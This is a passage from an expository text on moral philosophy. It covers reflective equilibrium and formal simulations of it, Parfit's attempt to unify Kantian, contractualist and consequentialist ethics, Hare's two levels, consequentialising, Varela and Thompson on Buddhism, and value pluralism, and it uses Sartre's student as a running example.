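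John Rawls gave the method its name and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He admitted only considered judgements, which people make when they know the relevant facts, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose from the answer. He also excluded judgements that people make hesitantly. The student is grieving and his own future is at stake, so his urge to avenge his brother would not qualify, and few of his other opinions about his own case would. He might do better to start with judgements about other families.

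Joseph Raz objected to leaving out hesitant judgements, because a person's doubts may be better than her convictions. For example, someone with far-right views might feel a faint pull towards equality. If she has to ignore it because she isn't confident about it, she will never find out whether a good principle supports it. David Lewis was more permissive than Rawls and treated both intuitions and theories as opinions to bring into equilibrium.

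### One round of adjustment

Suppose the student starts with two judgements that he formed before the war. He thinks it was right for a woman he knew to refuse a post abroad because her disabled brother depended on her, and right for a doctor to leave his healthy family to work in an epidemic. He looks for a principle that covers both and tries "do whatever helps the most people". This fits the doctor, but it implies that the woman should have gone abroad if she could have helped more people there. He is surer of his judgement about the woman than of the principle, so he changes the principle to "help as many others as you can, unless someone depends on you and nobody else can take your place".

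He then tries the new principle on other cases. It implies that his elder brother was right to join the army, since their mother still had a son at home, which the student has always believed. But it also implies that a neighbour, whom the student had thought a coward, did nothing wrong by staying behind to nurse his father. This time he keeps the principle and gives up the judgement.

His principle now implies that he should stay with his mother. Someone else could have started with the same judgements and reached a different conclusion, for instance that the woman was free to refuse the post but had no duty to. Goodman's and Rawls's descriptions don't settle which of these adjustments is better.

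### Narrow and wide equilibrium

The student has reached at most a narrow equilibrium, in which a person finds principles to match her initial judgements and changes only a few of those judgements. Rawls thought ethics should aim for a wide equilibrium. To reach one, a person also has to consider rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and she may change her mind completely. Michael DePaul gives the example of a conversion to the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche. Ideally, a person would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, but Rawls doubted that anyone could.

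Norman Daniels developed wide reflective equilibrium and emphasised background theories, such as theories of what a person is or how societies work. Śāntideva's argument for impartial concern illustrates how such a theory can matter. Most people think they may favour themselves, and a principle of prudence fits that judgement. If persons have no lasting self, as Śāntideva believed, both lose some of their support, even though they still fit each other.

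A background theory helps only if a person has independent reasons to accept it. Suppose I am convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and I notice that this follows from two other claims: nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and nobody is responsible for their choices. If I believe the claim about responsibility only because it leads to the conclusion I wanted, it doesn't support that conclusion. Daniels therefore requires background theories to rest on different judgements from those that support the principles. Śāntideva's theory seems to meet this requirement, because Buddhists also argue for not-self on grounds unrelated to altruism.

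### A formal model

Critics have long complained that talk of fit and adjustment is too vague to assess. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, responded with a model that a computer can run. It contains a fixed list of claims and their negations, along with the logical relations between them. An agent has a set of judgements, which are the claims she currently accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of claims that serve as her principles. The model scores the combination as follows:

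Z = α<sub>A</sub> × A + α<sub>S</sub> × S + α<sub>F</sub> × F

The three weights add up to 1, and each of the other terms has a maximum of 1.

- Account (A) measures how well the theory matches the current judgements. It equals 1 − (a/N)², where N is the number of claims on the list, not counting negations. The penalty a goes up by 1 for each judgement that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication that the agent has not accepted.
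- Systematicity (S) rewards theories that imply a lot with few principles. It equals 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², where p is the number of principles and q is the number of claims they imply, including themselves.
- Faithfulness (F) measures how many of her starting judgements the agent has kept. It equals 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number she has dropped or reversed.

The agent first picks the theory that gives the highest score with her present judgements. She then picks the judgements that give the highest score with that theory, and alternates between these two steps until neither would raise the score. She is in full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and judgements scores higher and her judgements are exactly what her theory implies.

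Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four claims, which come from a reconstruction of an article by Judith Jarvis Thomson:

- **Judge:** a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- **Switch:** a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
- **Bridge:** a person on a bridge must not push a man in front of a trolley to save five.
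- **Prohibition:** one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

The agent starts by accepting the first three. Prohibition implies Judge and Bridge but contradicts Switch. With Freivogel's weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the formulas give these scores.

| Theory and judgements | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, Switch and Bridge as separate principles, Prohibition rejected | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |
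| Prohibition as the theory, starting judgements unchanged | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Prohibition as the theory and also accepted as a judgement, Switch kept | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
| Prohibition as the theory and also accepted as a judgement, Switch reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

The agent adopts Prohibition because one principle then covers two of her three judgements. She then reconsiders her judgement about Switch. After weighting, reversing it lowers faithfulness by 0.006 and raises account by 0.034, so she now thinks the bystander must let the five die. The result is a full equilibrium. Thomson reached the same conclusion about the bystander in the 2008 article.

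The model drops the judgement about Switch because it is outnumbered, although it may be the one people hold most firmly. Most respondents in the PhilPapers survey would turn the trolley. The model cannot represent more confidence in one judgement than in another, though Beisbart and colleagues say this would be easy to add.

The result also depends on the weights. If faithfulness counted more than four times as much as systematicity, keeping all three judgements as separate principles would score higher than reversing Switch. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether they vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. The student would have to decide how much weight to give simplicity relative to the convictions he started with, a problem similar to the one he had when he needed an exchange rate between two moralities.

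### What the simulations found

Critics of reflective equilibrium often object that people who start from different judgements will finish with different ones. To test this, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven claims and gave each set to two agents with randomly chosen starting judgements. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these reached only one. In 2,444 pairs, both agents reached only one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (about 27%) they reached the same one.

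Agents who did not agree completely often came closer together. Two sets of judgements are compatible if someone could consistently accept both. Among pairs that reached full equilibrium, the share with compatible judgements rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with every other set, so part of the increase came from agents removing their own contradictions rather than settling differences with each other. The average similarity of their judgements, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.46 to 0.57.

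Freivogel also tested the charge that the method can justify anything. For each of 30 sets of logical relations, he ran the model from all 2,186 possible starting points. Typically, about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but they ended in only about 22 different sets of judgements. The method therefore eliminates most combinations of claims, but it did not eliminate any individual claim. In all 30 cases, every claim on the list was part of some equilibrium, and so was its negation.

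The agents in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) agree much less. They meet cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone thinks of a new example. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYNY, and a rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an agent's intuition about a case conflicts with her rule, she can change the central case, change the limit, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. Groups of ten agents who worked alone and had little in common reached, on average, close to ten different equilibria.

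Agents in a group agreed more often when they all started with the same rule, considered the cases in the same order, ranked the features the same way, had intuitions about the same proportion of cases and tended to resolve conflicts the same way. Even then they did not always agree. Having more intuitions made agreement less likely, because each conflict between an intuition and a rule was another chance for two agents to choose differently.

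Baumgaertner and Lassiter count two agents as agreeing only if they have the same rule and classify every case the same way, so their results leave out the kind of partial agreement Freivogel measured. Their agents also never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. This guarantees that each agent reaches an equilibrium, but it departs from Rawls, who regarded even firm convictions as provisional. The model may therefore exaggerate how much careful people would end up disagreeing.

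Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, examined how much the results of Beisbart and colleagues' model depend on its settings. They ran four versions of the model with 36 combinations of weights, for a total of 576,000 set-ups. In the original version, only 9.3% of the end points were full equilibria. The share was 23.5% in a version whose penalties rise in proportion to the number of mismatches instead of its square. One reason Freivogel gives for preferring the square is that each further mismatch should add a larger penalty than the one before. Freivogel's earlier study had a much higher success rate, partly because he had chosen weights that tend to produce full equilibria. Freivogel and Cacean conclude that the model's performance depends crucially on the weights, the number of claims and the starting judgements.

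The measure of systematicity also has an odd consequence. Freivogel points out that any theory with a single principle gets the maximum score, however little it implies. In the trolley example, an agent could make Switch her whole theory, reject Prohibition and stop having any opinion about the judge or the bridge. She would score 0.975, well above the 0.913 she would get for keeping all three judgements.

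These models all leave out much of what people do when they reason about ethics. The agents cannot discuss their disagreements, and most of the simulations use meaningless symbols in random logical relations, which may be nothing like those between real moral claims. Realistic examples are also too large for the original version to handle. A fuller reconstruction of Thomson's article has 25 claims, and Freivogel and Cacean calculate that an agent would have to compare about 850 billion possible sets of judgements each time she revised her own. The simulations are good evidence that following the method does not guarantee agreement, but weak evidence about how often real people would agree.

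### Whether the method only reshuffles prejudices

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that believing something confidently does not make it credible. If the judgements we start with are prejudices, they will still be prejudices after we make them consistent. Peter Singer gave an evolutionary reason to distrust such judgements. Brain scans show more activity in areas associated with emotion when people think about pushing the man off the bridge than when they think about the switch. Singer argues that our ancestors evolved strong reactions to killing at close quarters, whereas switches are too recent to have shaped our instincts. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago or only in the last two centuries.

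Folke Tersman replies that a wide equilibrium can take this argument into account. If Singer's evolutionary explanation is right, it belongs among the background theories, and anyone it convinces should give up Bridge or at least trust it less. Evidence that philosophers' judgements vary with the order in which they consider cases can also lead someone to give up a judgement or trust it less. Singer's argument also depends on a considered judgement of his own, that the age of a method of killing is morally irrelevant. Almost everyone would agree with him, but this judgement is still an intuition, so critics of intuition rely on some intuitions too.

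Tersman's reply works for prejudices that someone has exposed, but it doesn't protect against those nobody has noticed yet. Brandt can fairly say that we don't know how many of these there are. A defender of reflective equilibrium can answer that every other method has the same weakness, since people can correct only the errors they have some way of finding.

### Whether it can justify bad starting points

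Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath press the objection with an extreme case. A person could be calm, well informed and disinterested, and still judge that killing people at random is morally required. On Rawls's definition, this is a considered judgement. If the person is sure enough of it, the judgement may survive every adjustment, and the method would then seem to justify it.

Most defenders of the method reject the remedy of excluding unreasonable judgements at the start, because people would first need a standard of reasonableness, and they disagree about that as much as about ethics. T. M. Scanlon has a better reply, which is that we need not regard someone's conclusions as justified just because she looked for equilibrium conscientiously. We can retrace the steps where she and we diverged and ask who made the better decision at each one. Carl Knight similarly compares the killer to a scientist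 who begins with an unshakeable belief in creationism. The scientist's results are unreasonable, but that does not discredit the scientific method.

Scanlon's reply is convincing, but it gives up the idea that equilibrium is enough to justify a view. To say that the killer made a bad decision, we must rely on our own judgements about killing, and she will say the same about us. When two people recheck how they reached their views and neither can find a mistake, Scanlon accepts that both views may be equally justified. He regards this as pluralism about justification rather than relativism, since it can be an objective fact that two views have equal support.

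### Whether it absorbs every rival

Defenders of wide equilibrium tend to respond to a criticism by adding it to the things a person should consider. Singer complained that this makes the method "close to vacuous". Raz argued that it leads back to ordinary philosophical argument about which methods and theories are best, so it is not really a method in moral philosophy.

Scanlon concedes that the charge is largely correct, but points out that reflective equilibrium still conflicts with some views about justification. It does not let anyone declare a class of judgements justified before the process begins, or exclude a class of considered judgements from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who break this rule, including Hare, who wanted to derive ethics from the logic of moral language. Husserl also seems to break it, since he thought that some insights into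 value are directly given and need no support from other beliefs.

Raz is right that this gives very little guidance. A person told to seek equilibrium still does not know whether to give up Switch or Prohibition. The model of Beisbart and colleagues answers that question, but only after someone has set the weights.

### Choosing between whole frameworks

Someone torn between frameworks can compare how well each fits her considered judgements. Suppose we add a fifth claim to the trolley example, that one should always save the greater number. If we ignore side effects, this utilitarian principle implies Switch and contradicts both Judge and Bridge. An agent who adopted it and revised her judgements to match would score 0.984 with Freivogel's weights. If she adopted Prohibition instead, she would score 0.996, because she would have to reverse only one judgement rather than two. If she had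 started with two cases like Switch and only one like Bridge, the utilitarian principle would have scored higher. A fair comparison of frameworks therefore needs a wide range of cases, and the arguments that might lead her to distrust her judgements about some of them.

This kind of comparison could also improve an agent's credences. If two frameworks fit her judgements about equally well after long reflection, she has a reason to divide her credence fairly evenly between them. She can then average or bargain as before.

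Rawls and Daniels define reflective equilibrium as a fit between judgements and principles, which appears to exclude particularists and some virtue ethicists from the start because their frameworks do not consist of principles. One could instead look for agreement among judgements at every level of generality, and Rawls's *Political Liberalism* contains a similar definition. A utilitarian would then end up with one very general judgement and a particularist with many specific ones.

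Buddhist ethics raises a different difficulty. Rawls assumed that ordinary people can judge well when they are calm and have nothing to gain. Buddhists think that greed, hatred and delusion distort nearly everyone's judgement and that it takes years of practice to weaken them. A beginner who tests Buddhist ethics against her present judgements may be relying on ones that the practice would change. But if she waits until she has practised for years, Buddhism will have helped to form the judgements she tests it against.

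The student may also not reach a wide equilibrium before the war ends. He can at least check whether he would give the same advice to a stranger in his position, and whether the principle behind his decision has implications he could not accept. When he has to leave or stay, he will have to act on whatever partial fit between his principles and judgements he has reached.

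## Combining frameworks into one theory

Someone who compares ethical frameworks with her considered judgements may find that each framework fits some of those judgements best. Utilitarianism explains why it is worse for a flood to kill fifty people than five, Kantian ethics why a lender has a complaint against a borrower who lied, and virtue ethics why we admire people who help gladly. She might conclude that the frameworks are partial views of one truth and try to combine them into one theory.

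The frameworks overlap a good deal, and a simple explanation is that their defenders are all responding to the same moral facts. They also tend to move towards one another's views when they answer objections, as Korsgaard did when she argued that Kantian ethics can permit lying to a murderer. But this agreement is weaker evidence of shared moral facts than it looks, because most moral philosophers learned the same prohibitions as children and would have rejected any theory that didn't support them.

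A synthesis can also be empty. It might contain only the verdicts the original frameworks already shared, or it might be one of those frameworks under a new name. A good synthesis should therefore explain why each framework went wrong where it did and guide action in cases where the frameworks' verdicts conflicted.

### How Parfit revises Kant's formula

Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) is the best-known attempt to combine ethical frameworks into one theory. He thought deep disagreement was one of the strongest reasons to doubt that there are moral truths. He hoped to show that Kantians, contractualists and rule consequentialists had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. He had already set out much of the argument in *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002).

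Parfit starts from Kant's universal law formula, which tests the maxims people act on. This causes a problem because a maxim can be a whole policy. *Responses* (Parfit, 2017) describes an egoist whose maxim is to do whatever is best for himself. He keeps his promises to protect his reputation, and he saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. He could not rationally will that everyone be an egoist, so the formula seems to condemn even the rescue. Parfit concludes that the test should apply to what people do, whatever policy lies behind it.

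The formula also fails to condemn some people who act wrongly. A man who treats women as inferior could will that everyone treat them that way, since he will never be a woman. Rich people who give nothing to the poor could will that all rich people do the same. They could also will that the poor give nothing to the rich, because the poor have nothing to give.

Rawls's remedy was a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they are. If they assume an equal chance of being anyone, self-interest leads them to maximise average well-being, a utilitarian result that Rawls wanted to avoid. He therefore denied them knowledge of the probabilities and argued that they would make the worst-off people as well off as possible. Parfit answered with a choice between two outcomes. In one, Green lives to 25 and a thousand other people live to 80. In the other, Green lives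 to 26 and the others live to 30. Rawls's argument implies that the second is better, though it takes fifty years from each of the thousand people to give Green one more. Rawls accepted that his argument was too extreme for such cases and applied it only to the basic structure of society.

Parfit prefers to let people know who they are. Each person imagines that she alone can decide which principles everyone will accept. According to Parfit's revised formula, people ought to act on the principles that everyone could rationally choose in this position. The sexist's principle fails because women could not rationally choose it. Nobody has to bargain, so the rich cannot exploit their stronger position.

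### From Kant to rule consequentialism

If people had reason to care only about themselves, no principle would pass this test. Parfit thinks people have strong reasons to care about their own well-being but can rationally care as much about the well-being of others. Suppose an earthquake has trapped you and a stranger called Black, and rescuers can save either your leg or her life. You could rationally choose either. If Black is young and can expect a good life, she could not rationally choose to die to save your leg. Saving her life is therefore the only act that both of you could rationally choose.

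The argument for rule consequentialism then runs as follows.

1. People ought to act on the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
2. If people know all the relevant facts, they can rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Everyone has sufficient reason to choose the principles whose acceptance would make things go best.
4. Everyone does not have sufficient reason to choose any other principles.
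5. So people ought to act on the principles whose acceptance would make things go best.

By "best", Parfit means what everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view. People may have impartial reasons to want benefits to go to those who are worse off, so the best outcome need not be the one with the greatest total happiness. Parfit's conclusion also differs from act consequentialism, because some people could not rationally choose that everyone accept act consequentialism when things would probably go worse if they did.

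The third step is demanding for anyone who would lose by the best principles. Parfit thinks a woman could rationally consent to rescuers leaving her to die so that they could save five others. It is harder to believe that a father could rationally choose a principle that would lead to his child's death. In *On What Matters*, Parfit replies that the principles would apply to everyone at all times, so many other people would die under a worse set. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the father's choice depend on how many strangers there will ever be.

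Parfit defends the fourth step most convincingly for goods that nobody owns or has a special claim to, when dividing them differently wouldn't change the total benefit. Act utilitarianism then permits any division, even one that gives some people nothing. But no one could rationally choose a principle that gave them less than an equal share, and only equal division gives no one less. The step is more doubtful in other cases. In *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, Otsuka (2009) disputes Parfit's claim that people would lack decisive reasons to choose principles that prohibit harming. Parfit doesn't let people reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, since his formula has to determine which acts are wrong. His opponents therefore need a reason against harming one person to save others that doesn't already assume it is wrong.

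### Scanlon's contractualism and the Triple Theory

Parfit connects his Kantian formula with Scanlon's test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. If there is only one principle that everyone could rationally choose, then for every alternative, at least one person has a decisive reason to refuse it. Parfit infers that nobody's objection to the one principle could be as strong as that person's objection to the alternative, so nobody could reasonably reject the one principle.

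The two theories still give different verdicts unless Scanlon drops two restrictions. Parfit (2021) argues in *Improving Scanlon's contractualism* that he should. One restriction prevents people from adding their complaints together. Suppose doctors can give one person twenty more years of life or give a thousand people five more years each. Scanlon compares the complaints one at a time, so the one person's claim is stronger. Parfit thinks the thousand could reasonably object that together they would lose 5,000 years.

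The other restriction excludes appeals to how good or bad an outcome is in itself. Parfit's example is an energy policy that would greatly lower the quality of life in future centuries. If a different policy would have led to different people being born, this one harms no particular person, so nobody has a personal complaint against it. Parfit thinks people could still reject it because it would make things go much worse.

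With these changes, the three theories combine into the Triple Theory. On this theory, an act is wrong just when it violates a principle that would make things go best, that is the only relevant principle everyone could rationally will, and that no one could reasonably reject. The theory does well on the first half of the test for a good synthesis. On Parfit's account, Kant went wrong by asking only what the agent could will, Scanlon by ignoring numbers, and act consequentialists by judging each act separately. The theory also determines what the doctors should do in a case on which contractualists and consequentialists disagreed.

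The combined theory would probably not settle whether Sartre's student should fight or stay with his mother. Mothers who depended on their last son could hardly choose a principle that sent all such sons to fight, and people living under occupation could hardly choose one that kept them all at home. Everyone might be able to choose a principle that permitted either, but the student would still have to decide between them.

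### Whether the agreement is real

*On What Matters* includes commentaries by Scanlon, Susan Wolf, Allen Wood and Barbara Herman. Several of them objected that Parfit had secured agreement by changing the theories. Herman argued that Kant's ethics assesses how a person reasons and wills, so a formula without maxims leaves out its main subject. Morgan (2009) similarly argues that Parfit significantly misrepresents Kant. In a book discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Husain Sarkar contends that nobody can use Kant to support consequentialism in this way.

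Parfit replies that he is revising Kant's theory to save it, as sailors jettison cargo to save the passengers and crew. Many Kantians had regretfully decided that the universal law formula could not work, but he thinks two changes rescue it. He also claimed only that Kant's principles have consequentialist implications, not that Kant was a consequentialist.

Wolf objects that respect for autonomy often rules out treating people in ways they do not actually consent to, even if they could rationally consent. Parfit answers that people have rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. This gives Wolf the verdicts she wants, but unless Parfit can show that these rights follow from his formula, he has added a fourth element to the theory. Wolf also doubts that the three traditions need uniting, since each captures something important. Parfit agrees that different theories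 can all be true, provided they don't contradict each other.

Wood objected to Parfit's method because he thought that runaway-trolley cases leave out people's rights and entitlements and so encourage the assumption that only states of affairs have value. Parfit replied that most philosophers who use these cases, including Philippa Foot and Judith Thomson, have done so to argue against consequentialism.

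Scanlon raised the most serious problem for the final step. It may be rational to accept a great sacrifice and also reasonable to reject a principle that demands it. The woman who could rationally let rescuers leave her to die might still have a fair complaint against a principle that allowed them to kill her for the same purpose. Parfit can say that the five have a stronger complaint, but only if their claims can be added together, which is one of the points he asked Scanlon to concede.

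Parfit's changes to Kant seem better motivated than his changes to Scanlon. Anyone troubled by the sexist's universal law has a reason to ask what everyone could will, whether or not she likes consequentialism. But the restrictions Parfit removes from Scanlon's theory are much of what separated it from consequentialism, so the revised theory's agreement with consequentialism is weak evidence that the two were describing the same truth.

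Murphy thinks the theorists may be converging on one theory, but that it is the wrong one. Real lawmakers can judge a rule by its effects because enforcement makes most people comply. A moral theorist can't count on that compliance, and Murphy denies that it matters morally what effects a principle would have if people accepted it. Parfit ends with the fairly modest claim that we have strong reasons to accept the Triple Theory, but could justifiably reject it if it conflicted too often with our intuitions.

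### Hare's two levels

In *Moral Thinking*, Hare combined ordinary moral rules with utilitarianism by assigning them to different levels of thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned as children, such as keeping promises, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they decide which principles to teach and what to do when principles conflict. Hare thought critical thinking requires people to imagine themselves in the position of everyone their choice affects and to satisfy those preferences as far as possible overall. An archangel with perfect knowledge and no bias could think critically all the time. Humans have too little time and information and deceive themselves too easily, so they need both levels.

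Hare could therefore explain why almost everyone recoils from the doctor who kills one patient to save five. People who recoil do far more good than people who would stop to calculate, because real doctors could hardly ever be sure of the results or of keeping the killing secret. On this view, the intuition is valuable but unreliable in an invented case where the doctor is sure of both.

Hare regarded his theory as Kantian as well as utilitarian, because it asks people to choose principles they could accept for everyone. Gibbard (2012), in *Five Girls on a Rock*, reports that most of Kant's followers have thought the theory's claim to be Kantian bogus, but he suspects that Hare may have a point. If killing a man for his organs to save five others fails to respect his humanity, it is not obvious how letting the five die respects theirs. Rawls objected that imagining oneself in everyone's position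 is like imagining a single person living all those lives, and that someone who does this may forget that a benefit to one person cannot compensate another for a loss.

The two levels explain the Kantian's supposed mistakes better than they explain the utilitarian's. People follow Kantian rules from day to day, but utilitarianism is always the final standard. In principle, the theory gives people a way to settle conflicts between rules. The student's duties to his mother and his country conflict, so he would have to think critically and compare the preferences of everyone concerned. That is close to the expected-value calculation he could not complete, and he would have to do it while grieving for his brother.

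### Rewriting a theory as a ranking of outcomes

Consequentialising means turning a theory into a form of consequentialism that gives the same verdicts. One counts whatever is wrong under the theory as making an outcome worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses the example of Abe, who can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Under common-sense morality, he should keep his promise. If every broken promise were equally bad, he would instead have to break it, because two broken promises are worse than one. The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking of outcomes in which that agent's own broken promises count for more. In the table below, they count ten times as much.

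| Outcome | Impartial value | Value for Abe | Value for Bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe breaks his promise, the others keep theirs | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| Abe keeps his promise, the others break theirs | −2 | −2 | −11 |

Abe should now keep his promise, because −2 is better than −10. But he should break it if doing so would prevent eleven other people from breaking theirs. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* suggests reproducing an absolute prohibition, such as a ban on lying, by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Averaging this theory with others would bring back the problem of fanaticism.

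In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argues that some theories cannot be recast as forms of consequentialism. He takes consequentialism to require a single ranking of possible worlds that everyone ought to maximise, and he shows such a theory must meet three conditions.

- **Agent neutrality:** when two people face the same possible outcomes, the same choices are right for both. Abe's theory breaks this condition, because it tells each person to avoid breaking promises personally. Brown thinks separate rankings give up the idea of one good that everyone should maximise. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, replies that a theory with agent-neutral value can still include such constraints.
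- **No moral dilemmas:** some option is always permissible. A complete ranking of finitely many outcomes always has at least one at the top, so it cannot represent a theory on which the student does wrong whether he stays or leaves.
- **Dominance:** if one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the second is never right when the first is available. Suppose a theory permits any option that produces at least 80% of the greatest possible well-being. When the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the minimum is 96, so the first is right and the second wrong. Replace the 120 with 60 and the minimum falls to 80, which makes both right.

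Even when the rewritten theory gives the same verdicts as the original, it may lose the original's explanation for them. A believer may think lying is wrong because God forbids it. In the rewritten theory, lying is still wrong, but only because outcomes in which the agent lies rank lower. Kant objected to a false promise because the lender could not agree to it, but in the rewritten theory the promise is wrong because of its place in a ranking. Some philosophers, including James Dreier, reply that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the two theories still give a person different explanations of why she should keep a promise.

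One can also do the reverse and "Kantianise" utilitarianism by declaring that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. Since either framework can absorb the other, consequentialising gives no reason to think that either is right. It doesn't explain anyone's mistakes, and it doesn't change what Abe should do under the original theory. It is more useful as a tool. The philosopher Seth Lazar, for example, rewrites his own non-consequentialist theory as a ranking so that he can apply decision theory to cases where people are unsure of the facts.

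### Joining phenomenology and Buddhism

*The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, combines cognitive science with Buddhism by using mindfulness meditation to study experience. The book argues that cognitive science had no disciplined way to do this. Husserl had tried to supply one, but Varela, Thompson and Rosch thought his phenomenology was too theoretical and gave people no practice for changing how they attend, which meditation does. Meditators look for a lasting self and do not find one, and the book compares this with the finding that the brain has no central controller. It also draws on Nāgārjuna to argue that neither the mind nor the world has a fixed foundation. Varela, Thompson and Rosch thought that people who fully accepted this would become less self-centred and more compassionate.

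Varela developed the ethical side in *Ethical Know-How*, based on lectures he gave in Bologna in 1991. He argued that philosophers pay too much attention to deliberate judgement, and that most good conduct is skilled and immediate, as when someone sees a person fall and goes to help. In his view, people start to deliberate when that skill fails. He cited the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who thought anyone would feel alarm on suddenly seeing a child about to fall into a well. Mencius advised people to extend such feelings to situations where the right response is less obvious. Varela added that people respond better as they learn through practice that the self is less solid than it seems.

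This synthesis explains what each source lacked, at least by its own 1991 account. Husserl had described experience without training it, while cognitive scientists had left experience out of their study of the mind. The synthesis is less helpful when skilled responses conflict. The student already feels for both his mother and his occupied country, and Mencius's advice to extend a feeling doesn't tell him which one to extend.

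Thompson later withdrew part of the diagnosis. In *Mind in Life* (2007), he wrote that *The Embodied Mind* had treated Husserl unfairly. He also criticised the book's picture of Buddhism, first in a new introduction to it (2016) and then at greater length in *Why I Am Not a Buddhist* (2020). He thinks the book relied on Buddhist modernism when it treated meditation as a way of observing the mind as it really is. Buddhist modernism arose in Asia in the nineteenth century, partly in response to colonial rule and Christian missionaries. It presents Buddhism as a rational science of the mind and plays down ritual and rebirth. Thompson argues that meditation also shapes the mind, and that meditators learn from their tradition what to look for and how to describe it.

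If Thompson is right, meditators' reports of finding no self are not independent evidence for the doctrine of not-self, because many meditators learned the doctrine along with the practice. Their reports therefore give weaker support to the claim that Buddhists and cognitive scientists have discovered the same thing. Thompson still values conversation between the traditions, but he thinks each should be free to challenge the other's assumptions, including the assumption that they agree.

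## Accepting several values that no theory unifies

Parfit and Hare each tried to bring rival ethical frameworks under one theory. Value pluralists think no such theory exists, because there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. For example, a woman may owe her friend both honesty and kindness without either being a means to the other or to some third value.

Monists hold that there is only one basic value. They can still agree that friendship, knowledge and beauty are good, by saying that these things make people happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains that the dispute between monists and pluralists cuts across the usual classification of ethical theories. W. D. Ross was a pluralist and a deontologist, while Railton's consequentialist recognises several goods and adds them into a weighted total. Ross and many later pluralists doubt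 that anyone can fix such weights in advance.

### Relativism, toleration and uncertainty

Value pluralism does not imply relativism, because a pluralist can hold that justice and mercy are valuable in every culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* cites Steven Lukes's suggestion that relativists explain moral conflict away by assigning the competing values to different people. Pluralists think that competing values often bind the same person.

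Pluralism also differs from political toleration. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen held a view much like modern pluralism, but he attacked John Stuart Mill's liberalism from a conservative position. A monist might favour toleration because persecution makes people miserable.

A pluralist also need not be uncertain. Suppose Sartre's student divides his credence between the morality of devotion and the wider morality, believing that only one is true. If he learned that it was the wider one, devotion would no longer give him any moral reason to act. A pluralist student could be sure that he had obligations to both his mother and his country, and nothing he learned about ethics would remove either obligation.

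### Ross's list of duties

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, lists seven kinds of duty, without claiming that the list is complete:

- **fidelity:** keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that people make when they enter a conversation;
- **reparation:** making up for wrongs one has done;
- **gratitude:** returning services one has received;
- **justice:** bringing people's happiness into line with their merit;
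- **beneficence:** making other people wiser, more virtuous or happier;
- **self-improvement:** making oneself wiser or more virtuous;
- **non-maleficence:** not injuring others.

Ross calls these prima facie duties. An act that fulfils one of them is the agent's actual duty unless something else of moral importance counts against it. He compares these duties to forces acting on a body. Gravity always pulls the body in a certain direction, but how the body moves depends on all the forces together.

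To reach a verdict, an agent works out which prima facie duties apply, studies the situation as fully as she can, and forms an opinion about which duty is most pressing. Ross thinks the general principles are self-evident to a mature person, much like the axioms of arithmetic, but that verdicts about particular acts are never certain. He compares them to judgements about a poem, since nobody can deduce how beautiful a poem is overall from a list of its merits and defects. He thinks duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude are usually very strict, and that not harming people generally comes before helping them. For the rest, he quotes Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception."

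Ross argues against a single principle mainly with the example of a promise that would do slightly more good broken than kept. Utilitarians can reply that breaking it would also weaken general trust, but Ross thinks the promise would still bind even if the good of breaking it slightly outweighed that damage. He also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it could not affect anybody's trust, but Ross thinks the man still ought to keep it. Hare would answer that we feel this way because we learned a useful rule for ordinary life. That may explain the feeling, but Ross could fairly ask why we should trust the utilitarian principle more than the conviction it contradicts.

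### Conflicts between real goods

Ross wrote about duties, whereas the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin wrote more about the goods around which people build lives and societies. In his 1988 lecture *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin argues that these goods conflict even when nobody has misunderstood them. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak without a decent existence, and strict justice leaves no room for mercy. He thought that a world in which all good things coexist was inconceivable, not merely out of reach, and that "every choice may entail an irreparable loss".

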